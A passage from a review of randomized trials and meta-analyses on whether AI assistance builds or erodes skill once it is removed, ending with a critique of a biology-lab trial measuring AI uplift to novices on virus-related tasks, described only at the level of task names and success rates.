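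Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, just short of statistical significance. Students with access also participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

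A final grade only partly measures unassisted performance, because it usually combines exams with homework and other work that students did while they had the tutor. Some students may also have lost marks for not handing work in. Students in the other sections could presumably use ChatGPT whenever they liked. And because there were only about 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could have shifted the result. The trial is good evidence that this tutor did not help students in their courses, but it does not settle whether the same students would have done worse without AI, either then or a month later. Their marks on supervised exams alone would make that easier to judge.

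### Losing a skill already held

Experienced doctors have skills to lose, unlike students and programmers who were learning something new and had little or no skill at the start. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can point out suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at several clinics performed without this help after they had begun to use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of examinations done without AI afterwards. If the patients were similar, the doctors had begun to miss about a fifth of the cases they would once have caught.

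In this observational study, the researchers did not randomly assign which doctors or patients got the AI, so the patients being compared may not have been similar. If clinics tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining examinations would have found fewer adenomas even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Differences in patients' ages or in how busy the clinics were could also have affected the results.

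Even if AI use caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to a computer marking suspicious spots may look less carefully on a day without it, just as Liu and colleagues' participants skipped problems they could probably have solved. A missed adenoma is equally dangerous either way, but a careless doctor might recover within days of being told about the problem, while one who had lost the skill would need retraining. The study can't show which happened because it had no fixed delay after the doctors' last use of the AI. To find out, researchers would have to keep the AI away from some of the doctors for several weeks and see whether their detection rate recovered.

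## Which AI trials found that gains lasted or that nothing was lost?

The doctors in the colonoscopy study may have become worse at working without AI. In other trials, people who had worked with an AI did as well once it was taken away as people who had never had it, and sometimes better.

A *null result*, or finding of "no difference", rules out a large gain or loss only if its margin of error is narrow. If the margin is wide, the AI could have done a lot of good or harm that the trial was too imprecise to detect.

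### A week after studying with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by the economists Contractor and Reyes, describes an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an assigned, unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI. Students in those rooms could use the web and ordinary ChatGPT, which was open on their screens and had no special instructions to hold back answers. The other students could use only the web.

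Everyone then took a five-question test without resources. About a week later, 205 of the students came back for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again without resources. Contractor and Reyes had not told them to expect more tests, and no one reported studying in between. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

| | Average without AI access | Difference with AI access | Difference in SD |
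|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, AI available | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | +0.34 |
| Test on the same day, no resources | 56.3% | +7.2 percentage points | +0.28 |
| Test a week later, no resources | 50.0% | +3.9 percentage points | +0.21 |
| Second essay a week later, no resources | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | +0.24 |

The gain on the same-day test is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but cheating probably accounts for some of it. About 11 percent of the AI group later admitted using forbidden resources during that test, compared with 1 percent of the others. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD.

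Neither the supervisors' records nor the students' own accounts show any cheating on the second test, a week later, so its results are more trustworthy. Its margin of error runs from roughly zero to a gain of 8 percentage points (p = 0.068). The unassisted essay also suggests a gain (p = 0.083), but it comes from the same students, so it is not independent confirmation. Both results fall slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.05). AI access probably produced a small lasting gain, and a substantial loss is unlikely.

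The gain on the second test was about half the gain on the first in percentage points, but three-quarters as large in standard deviations, because scores on the longer second test were less spread out. The two estimates are too imprecise to establish that the gain faded.

These figures compare everyone allowed to use AI with everyone who was not, but only about two-thirds of the first group used the ChatGPT account. If the whole effect came from those who used it, their gain was about 0.41 SD on the day and 0.30 SD a week later.

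Students who did not have AI in the experiment overestimated how much it would have helped them, guessing that it would have raised their second test score by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had access guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured effect of 3.9.

Nearly everyone in Contractor and Reyes's experiment used the full 35 minutes, with or without AI, so the result concerns how much students learn in a given amount of time. Students doing homework can stop when the essay is finished, and many use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning.

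### Why reading more and writing less might help

Students with AI access spent a smaller share of their time writing (down 5.3 percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching for information (up 4.4 points). They also enjoyed the work somewhat more. Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model to explain how this could lead to more learning for some students and less for others.

In the model, a student divides her effort between research, *r*, which means reading and searching, and writing, *w*. Both add to her knowledge, *K*:

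K = (θ_r + τ) r + θ_w w

The two θ terms stand for how much she learns from each unit of research and each unit of writing. The τ term is how much more she learns from research when an AI explains things to her, and it is zero if she has no AI. She wants both knowledge and a good essay, but she dislikes effort.

If the AI acts only as a tutor, τ goes up. She learns more from each unit of research and also does more research because it is more rewarding, so her knowledge rises.

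If she has the AI write the essay, her own work no longer affects its quality, so she puts less effort into both writing and research. Because she does less research, she gets less out of having a tutor. She may still learn something, since she values knowledge for its own sake, but she no longer has the other reason to work, which was to improve the essay.

In the model, whether AI access raises or lowers a student's knowledge depends on which of these effects is larger. Contractor and Reyes designed the model to explain their main results, so its agreement with those results is not evidence that it is right. But it also predicts that students who have the AI write for them will hand in better essays that day and lose this advantage when they write alone, while students who ask for explanations will keep what they learned.

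A research assistant read the students' chats and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. The table compares each group, in standard deviations, with all the students who had no AI access.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay, AI available | Second essay, no resources | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both kinds of use | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
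| Had ChatGPT do the work | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work went from far ahead to slightly behind, as the model predicts, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023). But there were only seven of them, so their true difference on the later test could be anything from a loss of about 1 SD to a gain of about 0.5 SD.

They had also chosen to use ChatGPT in this way, and may have cared less about the topic to begin with, so the contrast is weak evidence that handing over the writing caused students to learn less. It is still good evidence that an essay written with AI is a poor guide to what its author can write alone.

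### Learning from an example or a tutor

In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with an AI put in less effort than people who practised without it, but did better on an unassisted writing test a day later. That delay was much shorter than the one in the Middlebury experiment.

The researchers then ran a second experiment to find out what caused the gain. People who practised with the AI again did better than people who practised alone, but no better than people who were only shown a cover letter written by the AI, which they could not edit. Seeing a good example therefore seems to have been enough to produce the gain.

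This makes sense for a task like writing a cover letter, because someone who has never seen a good one can practise for an hour without learning what one looks like. The result is harder to extend to skills that people cannot learn from looking at a finished product, such as debugging.

Tutoring trials have also found gains, but what they show depends on what the tutor was compared with. Kestin and colleagues (2025) reported that an AI tutor outperformed active learning in a college physics course. This is a demanding comparison because active learning, in which students work on problems in class instead of just listening to a lecture, is already a good way to teach. However, Contractor and Reyes point out that students in this trial could choose how long to spend on the task, so the result may partly reflect differences in study time. The trial also did not test how the students would have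 done if they had worked through the same material by themselves.

### Help that left no detectable trace

The board-game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* found no significant difference in unassisted play. The AI group led by nearly six discs with assistance, but by only a quarter of a disc when everyone played two more rounds alone. The margin of error for the unassisted rounds runs from 0.58 discs worse to 1.09 discs better (about −0.2 to +0.35 SD).

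This estimate is precise enough to rule out that players kept most of their six-disc advantage. It doesn't quite rule out a loss as large as that of the Turkish students who used GPT Base, which was also about 0.2 SD. Since the players went straight on to the unassisted rounds, no one knows how either group would have played a week later.

The game was Othello, and the researchers gave the AI the best available move at every turn, so a player could do well just by asking for it. Players who asked for moves more often tended to score higher with the AI (a rank correlation of 0.375) and lower without it (−0.22), which helps to explain why assisted and unassisted scores were negatively correlated. Players who more often explained their own thinking to the AI did no better than others while they had it, but tended to do better afterwards (0.36).

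Players who explained their thinking in at least 40 percent of their messages finished the unassisted rounds 1.78 discs (0.59 SD) ahead of those who had never had the AI. But they may have been more thoughtful to begin with. The researchers had asked about players' skill and checked their first move before the AI became available, and neither measure explained the pattern. They concede, though, that both measures were crude and barely predicted how well people played alone.

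Another problem with comparing the groups is that the researchers required players with AI to send at least five messages but set no similar requirement for players without it. If impatient people dropped out of the AI group as a result, the remaining players would have looked better than they should, which could have hidden a small loss.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues also found a null result in a larger trial with professionals, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science, which was outside the consultants' expertise. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the others on all three tasks, which ChatGPT could not solve by itself, but lower than expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they knew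 more than the comparison group.

Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The computer reminders in McDonald's study similarly helped physicians only while they were receiving them.

### What workers kept

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 adults in Argentina on a realistic office problem. Participants read an email from their boss, examined several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Half the sample had little or no education beyond high school, and the rest had completed more than half of a degree or a similar qualification. Within each group, the researchers randomly chose who got an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

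Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with less education and by 0.83 SD among people with more. Everyone then worked without the assistant to explain the root cause of the same problem and recall some of its details. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not, a small gain that was about a seventh of the earlier one. Among people with more education, the gain was even smaller and not statistically significant.

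The trial therefore found no sign that people were worse off after losing the AI. But participants answered the follow-up questions immediately, about a case they had just worked on. Someone whose assistant had identified the root cause might have remembered it without becoming better at diagnosing business problems. Testing transfer would have required a new case, and Cruces and colleagues say that the follow-up was not meant as a general test of skill formation.

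They also found that people who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even when they put little effort into the task. On the follow-up questions, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also engaged with the task. As in the Middlebury experiment, people chose how to use the AI, so their motivation may explain the difference.

When workplace software fails, workers can lose access to an AI just as they do when a researcher takes it away. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI read each customer's messages and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. With the AI, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Cruces and colleagues put the gain at 30 to 34 percent for new or less skilled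 agents, with little effect on the most experienced.

Sometimes the AI stopped working, and agents had to answer customers without its suggestions. If they had learned from the suggestions rather than just passing them on, their work during these outages should have been better than it was before the company introduced the AI. Contractor and Reyes describe the findings as "consistent with learning", so this is a probable gain.

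An outage is a good test in some ways, because the agents were doing their real jobs and had not prepared for it. But it is closer to a test of unassisted performance than of retained learning. An agent may have read the AI's suggestions for a similar problem that same morning, and would usually still have the company's documents to consult. The agents had also gained experience since the AI arrived, and some of them would have improved without it. Because this was not a randomized trial, the researchers could not keep a comparable group of agents away from the AI for the whole period.

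In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month randomized trial at work. They gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Independent attorneys who did not know which lawyers had the tool scored the results. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that drafts written with the tool were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90.

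On day 90, the lawyers also reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the results by seniority. Senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 SD higher than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years of experience, showed no average gain, even though the tool had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used the tool had more strong scores and more weak ones than juniors who had not.

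The trial found a gain for senior lawyers. They had practised drafting with the AI, but the test asked them to review somebody else's draft, so they seem to have transferred what they learned to a related task. They may have sharpened their judgment by checking the AI's writing for three months. The test came immediately after those three months, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would last if they stopped using the tool.

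Based on the results for junior lawyers, Autor told *Fortune* that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, 2026). This trial provides little support for that warning, though the warning may be sound. Only 24 junior lawyers took the unassisted test, and seven of them were in the comparison group. With groups of 17 and seven, a rough calculation puts the margin of error at about 0.9 SD in either direction, so the juniors could have lost a great deal of skill or gained as much as the seniors did.

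The trial therefore can't establish that AI teaches experienced lawyers but not beginners, although Nordqvist's headline presents the result that way. Of the 133 lawyers who started, 42 did not complete every stage. If those who found the tool unhelpful were more likely to leave, the estimate of the seniors' gain may also be too high. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there. A repeat with a hundred junior lawyers in each group would cut the margin of error to about 0.3 SD, small enough to detect a gain as large as the seniors'.

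## Why do the AI trials disagree?

Chance explains some of the disagreement, especially in small samples such as the 24 junior patent lawyers. It is less likely to explain why the Turkish students scored lower after using GPT Base while the Middlebury students scored higher after using ordinary ChatGPT. These trials also differed in the kind of help the AI gave, how long people could study, what the comparison group did, and the content and timing of the later test.

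The most popular explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and not when the AI does it for them. This fits many of the results, but the evidence for it comes from comparing people who chose to use AI in different ways. Randomized evidence supports the narrower claims that the design of the tool affects learning and that an AI can look helpful or useless depending on what the comparison group was doing.

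### Who does the thinking?

Fan distinguishes the form of help that a trial assigns from the share of the work that the learner does. The assigned help is the tool and its settings, which may supply answers, hints or feedback on the learner's own attempt. The division of work covers who plans, produces, monitors, checks and corrects. The tool influences this division but doesn't determine it. For example, a student may keep asking for hints until they add up to the answer, or may cover up a full solution and try the problem first.

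Researchers can randomly assign which tool a student uses, but not how hard the student thinks. They could tell some students to ask only for explanations, but some would ignore the instruction, so the trial would measure the effect of giving it rather than the effect of following it. Fan counts three trials that randomized the form of help and none that randomized the division of work between student and tool.

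The Turkish trial, one of the three, randomly assigned classes to GPT Base or GPT Tutor, so the gap in their exam scores is good evidence that the tool's design matters. But GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't isolate the effect of making students think more. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes the same point about fact-checking tools. A trial that randomizes whether people see the AI's verdict before or after making their own judgment measures the effect of the whole interface. It doesn't show whether extra effort, closer reading of the evidence or something else produced that effect.

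In another of Fan's three trials, Alsaiari and colleagues varied the feedback an AI gave 329 students over a semester. The odds that students revised their work were about three times higher when the AI told them what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. Many novices could not act on the reflective prompts, so leaving all the thinking to the learner can also fail. In the third trial, Kumar and colleagues had adults practise responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided them. Their skills improved by 0.98 SD on most measures.

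*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) includes a result that is harder to reconcile with the popular explanation. Cao and colleagues had 199 American college students practise with feedback from GPT-5. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got hints first reported more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often, but scored lower on the test afterwards.

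Perhaps Cao's students had already tried the task when the answer appeared, whereas the Turkish students could ask for it before trying. If so, the order of trying and seeing would matter more than the amount of effort. But the trials of timing that Walker and colleagues describe don't agree either:

- In Germany, 334 university students studied economics for 25 minutes. Those who had a chatbot throughout did better than those who had to wait ten minutes for it, who in turn did better than those with only a textbook.
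- Among 97 American graduate students learning to debug code, those who had to write their own hints before seeing the AI's did not differ significantly on the final test from those who could see the AI's at once.
- In Spain, an algorithm decided when some of 105 students could use a chatbot. They scored higher than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot.

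The randomized trials support the claim that the form of help can affect learning, but not a general rule that tools should withhold answers.

To study how dividing the work between a person and an AI affects learning, researchers have had to group people after the fact by how they used the AI. The Middlebury students who asked for explanations, the programmers who asked about concepts and the online participants who asked for hints all did better later than people who had the AI do the task. The agreement among these three trials is less reassuring than it seems, because the same kind of self-selection could have affected all of them. In another trial in the Stanford review, Anand and Idan had 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, study machine learning for three days. Those who were better at prompting an AI and checking its output learned more from it, and they may also be more likely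 to ask for explanations.

*Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports that being able to copy and paste encouraged students to ask for solutions, which reduced their learning. To get closer to the cause, researchers could block copying and pasting for a random half of the students. This would change how those students work without changing the AI. Fan suggests a similar design, in which everyone has the same tool but different groups get different prompts about how to use it.

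### Could AI users finish early?

An AI can change how long students study as well as how much they learn per hour. Contractor and Reyes point out that many trials mix these effects, because students choose when to stop. Barcaui's trial, in which ChatGPT users did worse on a test 45 days later, is a clear case. According to Walker and colleagues, the ChatGPT users spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. They may have remembered less because they studied for 45 percent less time.

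Barcaui's result can still be right, since students who have ChatGPT outside a trial may also finish studying sooner. Study time was about equal in the Middlebury experiment, so both findings could be true of the same students.

Study time can't explain every loss. The Turkish classes had sessions of equal length, and the programmers who used AI finished hardly any sooner. Equal time also doesn't guarantee equal practice. In another trial in the Stanford review, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics program used by 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8. The tutor slowed the students down, so they answered fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test.

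The best test would randomly assign half of the AI users to stop when they liked and the rest to keep working. In related work, Anand and Idan gave some novice ChatGPT users extra time and others a roadmap of the concepts with a recommended order of study. The Stanford review reports some benefit from the roadmap but mentions none from the extra time.

### What did the comparison group do?

Because practice with an AI may beat no practice but not ordinary practice, Trattner recommends comparing it with both in the same trial.

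Trials with three groups show how much the choice of comparison group matters. In one that Walker and colleagues describe, 124 people studied cell division. Those with an AI that showed text and pictures scored higher than those with a text-only AI, but not higher than those who searched a textbook. In another, 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages using a chatbot, their own notes or both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. A researcher who had compared the chatbot with doing nothing might have reported a benefit.

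Some researchers have made almost exactly that comparison. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study in which nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Even a large randomized trial in Sierra Leone had a milder version of this problem. Teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and their students scored 0.258 SD higher than students who had ordinary lessons. But the Gemini lessons also included work in pairs, set objectives and class discussions, which may have produced some of the gain.

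In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked whether teaching methods matched in 63 comparisons between students who used ChatGPT and students who did not. The methods matched in only 11 comparisons and differed in 19. In 18 of those 19, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group, for example because only that group got feedback. The other 33 comparisons were described in too little detail to judge. In 38 of the 63, it was impossible to tell whether the groups had studied for the same amount of time.

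The choice of comparison group still doesn't explain why the Middlebury students gained and Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost. In both trials, the comparison group could search the web, the AI group had an ordinary assistant that would do the work on request, and participants took a test on the same day.

### What did the test ask, and when?

Trials have found both gains and losses on same-day tests and on later ones, so timing alone doesn't explain why they disagree. The Turkish students did worse on the same day and Barcaui's students did worse after 45 days, while the Middlebury students did better both on the same day and a week later. In a small trial of 58 American high-school students, those who studied with an interactive AI platform also did better than those who used a digital textbook, both immediately and three to seven days later. A delay may still change the size of an effect,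 but few trials can measure by how much.

The test's content may matter more. In the trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, some students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. For them, the AI tutor improved results on one item they had practised but not on the broader test. A test of only practised items could have made the improvement look general.

The kind of knowledge tested might also explain why the Middlebury and programmer results differ. The Middlebury test asked about facts and mechanisms, which a student can learn by reading an AI's explanation. The programmers fell furthest behind on debugging, and the Turkish exam required students to solve problems themselves. In both trials, the AI had often done that work during practice. The senior patent lawyers also fit this pattern, because they checked drafts in both practice and the test. The cover-letter experiment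 fits less well, because people wrote better after just seeing a good example. This explanation is only a conjecture, because it rests on a few trials that differed in many other ways.

### What do the reviews conclude?

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI appears more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. This conclusion relies partly on comparisons between people who chose how to use the AI. The review covers 52 studies, up from 20 in an earlier edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), but the reviewers could not tell whether learning gains last beyond about a week. Most of the new studies of students took place in universities rather than schools.

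Meta-analyses reach firmer conclusions. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 articles, mostly on university students, and found an average effect of 0.70 SD in favour of ChatGPT (reported as Hedges' g, an SD effect with a small correction for sample size). Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and found a larger effect, 0.87 SD, but the journal retracted their paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis.

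Averages like these will be too high if there is *publication bias*, meaning that studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalysed Wang and Fan's data. Their corrected estimate was 0.37 SD, and they concluded that the data no longer gave evidence of an effect. Bartoš and others then examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor who audited 14 of these meta-analyses, suggests that journals' calls for papers are one source of the bias. According to Barshay, he found that two-thirds of the calls on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

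*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful of the meta-analyses. It covers only mathematics, and the researchers update it every two months. The November 2026 version includes 37 studies with 6,061 participants and finds an average effect of 0.52 SD, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true average) of 0.32 to 0.72. An earlier version, which Fan cites, gave an average of 0.42 and reported substantial publication bias. The current version finds weak evidence against such bias. Correcting for it lowers the estimate only to 0.50 but widens the interval to between 0.00 and 0.72.

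The average effect was 0.68 SD when students used AI alongside a teacher and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. This is limited evidence for keeping teachers involved, because only four studies tested replacement and their average effect could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.52 SD. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways. Only 12 of the 37 studies randomly assigned individual students, and the average effect in those 12 was 0.35 SD.

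Strohmaier and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.42. If the effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.52, about one study in ten would have a negative true effect. Some trials can therefore find losses even though the average effect is positive, and the average poorly predicts the effect of any particular tool.

### What happens when a meta-analysis mixes assisted and unassisted scores?

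A meta-analysis that combines scores students got with AI and scores they got without it measures neither assisted performance nor learning. Lawson and colleagues found that 48 of the comparisons in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis tested students' knowledge or skills directly, but that in seven of these the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one of the seven, the ChatGPT group translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand.

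A little arithmetic shows how such scores can hide a loss. Suppose AI raises scores by 1 SD when students have it during the test and lowers them by 0.2 SD when they don't. With seven comparisons of the first type and 41 of the second, all weighted equally, the average is:

(7 × 1.0 + 41 × (−0.2)) / 48 = −0.025

In this example, AI helps a great deal during the test and does harm afterwards, but a reader would conclude that it makes no difference.

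However, the seven comparisons can't explain Deng and colleagues' whole result. If the other 41 showed no effect, the seven would need an implausible average effect of 4.8 SD to produce an overall effect of 0.70. Most of the reported benefit must come from tests without ChatGPT, so it matters whether those tests compared similar groups.

ChatGPT users did significantly better in 27 of the 41 comparisons that Lawson and colleagues examined. The groups clearly matched on teaching methods, study time and practice with the kind of task on the test in only one of these 27. In 11, the groups clearly differed on at least one of these, and the other 15 reported too little to judge. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *ChatGPT in education* that vague descriptions of the teaching, unsuitable comparison groups and tests with unclear links to lasting learning make it impossible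 to credit ChatGPT with the gains.

This criticism is a strong objection to the figure of 0.70, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help. None of the nine comparisons that found no difference had clearly matched groups either, so poor matching was common whatever the result. Weidlich and colleagues accept that the pooled effects might understate or overstate the benefit. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to asking whether AI works in education. She told Barshay that it is like asking whether mathematics teaching works, which depends on how people teach it.

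Strohmaier and colleagues excluded studies they could not trust and analysed 13 features that might explain why results differ. These included when the test took place, but not whether students could use AI during it. Only three of their 74 results come from delayed tests. These average 0.72 SD, compared with 0.51 for immediate tests, but three results are too few to show whether the effect of AI grows, fades or stays the same over time.

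## What have trials of AI and misuse measured so far?

Few education researchers give delayed tests, and misuse researchers have given none. The main trials of AI and misuse all scored work that participants did while they had the AI. None then tested participants without it to see what they had learned, so the results concern assisted performance. The largest laboratory trial is harder to interpret than the others because its participants practised for eight weeks and had probably learned a good deal by the time they succeeded.

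### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices the use of a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

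The trial randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only group and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the group assignments were known. The trial then ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out which method to use, pick the right materials from a long list, and learn to operate the equipment. Staff taught them only safety. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from checked whether it met a fixed standard.

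Hong and colleagues called three of the five tasks the core tasks, because anyone building a virus in a laboratory would need to do all three. The participants worked with a harmless virus. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
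| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the estimate is rough, and AI access could have done anything from lower the completion rate by about 10 percentage points to raise it by about 7. That range still rules out the 15-point increase implied by a separate survey, in which specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without.

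The best evidence that the AI helped comes from cell culture, the task of keeping living cells healthy over several generations. The AI group led by 13.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to +28 (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was 17 points and statistically significant (p = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for comparing several tasks, and each additional comparison raises the chance that at least one result will look good by luck.

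The AI group also succeeded at cell culture sooner, after an average of 33 days instead of 39. The researchers counted people who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days, so the difference reflects both faster successes and a larger number of them.

AI users tended to get further even in tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because participants had to complete each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead carries over to later steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean AI made success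 less likely, to 2.62.

### Help and practice in the same score

Suppose two participants in the AI group both hand in healthy cells in the sixth week. One has done the procedure so often that she no longer looks anything up, while the other asks the AI what to do at every stage. The trial counts both as successes, even though the second, unlike the first, might be unable to do the procedure without the AI.

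Participants in both groups could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, which gave them plenty of time to learn. In the internet-only group, the typical person who succeeded needed eight attempts at measuring liquids and four at cell culture, so these participants probably learned something along the way.

A late success in the AI group can therefore come from the help someone has that day, from skill built up over earlier weeks, or from both. The difference between the groups can too. The table shows three invented ways to split the lead in cell culture, rounded to 14 points, between these two effects, assuming they add together.

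| Effect of having the AI that day | Effect of what people had learned with it | Lead with the AI | Lead if the AI were removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +14 | 0 | +14 | 0 |
| +20 | −6 | +14 | −6 |
| +4 | +10 | +14 | +10 |

The trial's results fit all three rows. The AI users learned exactly as much as the internet-only group in the first row, less in the second, and more in the third.

Only a test without the AI could distinguish these cases, and Hong and colleagues report no such test in the paper or its appendices. At the end of the study, participants answered surveys and took a non-verbal reasoning test, but nobody in the AI group had to repeat a laboratory task without the AI.

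Successful AI users typically needed three attempts at cell culture, one fewer than people without AI. This doesn't show how much they learned either. The AI may have taught them faster, but they may also have had less practice at noticing and fixing their own mistakes, like Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who ran into fewer errors with an AI and then did worst on debugging questions.

AI users could also get better at using the AI. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors explains that such trials measure a model's ability together with the user's ability to draw on it. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture, although a photograph might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Someone who learns to send photographs has gained a skill that a test without AI doesn't measure.

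Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users came to think the AI had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to meet people's practical needs. AI users might also have needed less help as they learned. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in movements and judgments that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

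Active Site describes the trial as a test of whether AI increases novices' skills. The METR account describes it more precisely as a test of whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do. The trial can determine this, at least for models that are now more than a year old.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

Many people attributed the low success rates to laboratory work's dependence on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If they were right, improving the written advice would make little difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation by going back to the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

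The DNA task required people to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. Choosing takes no manual skill, and an AI ought to be good at it. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

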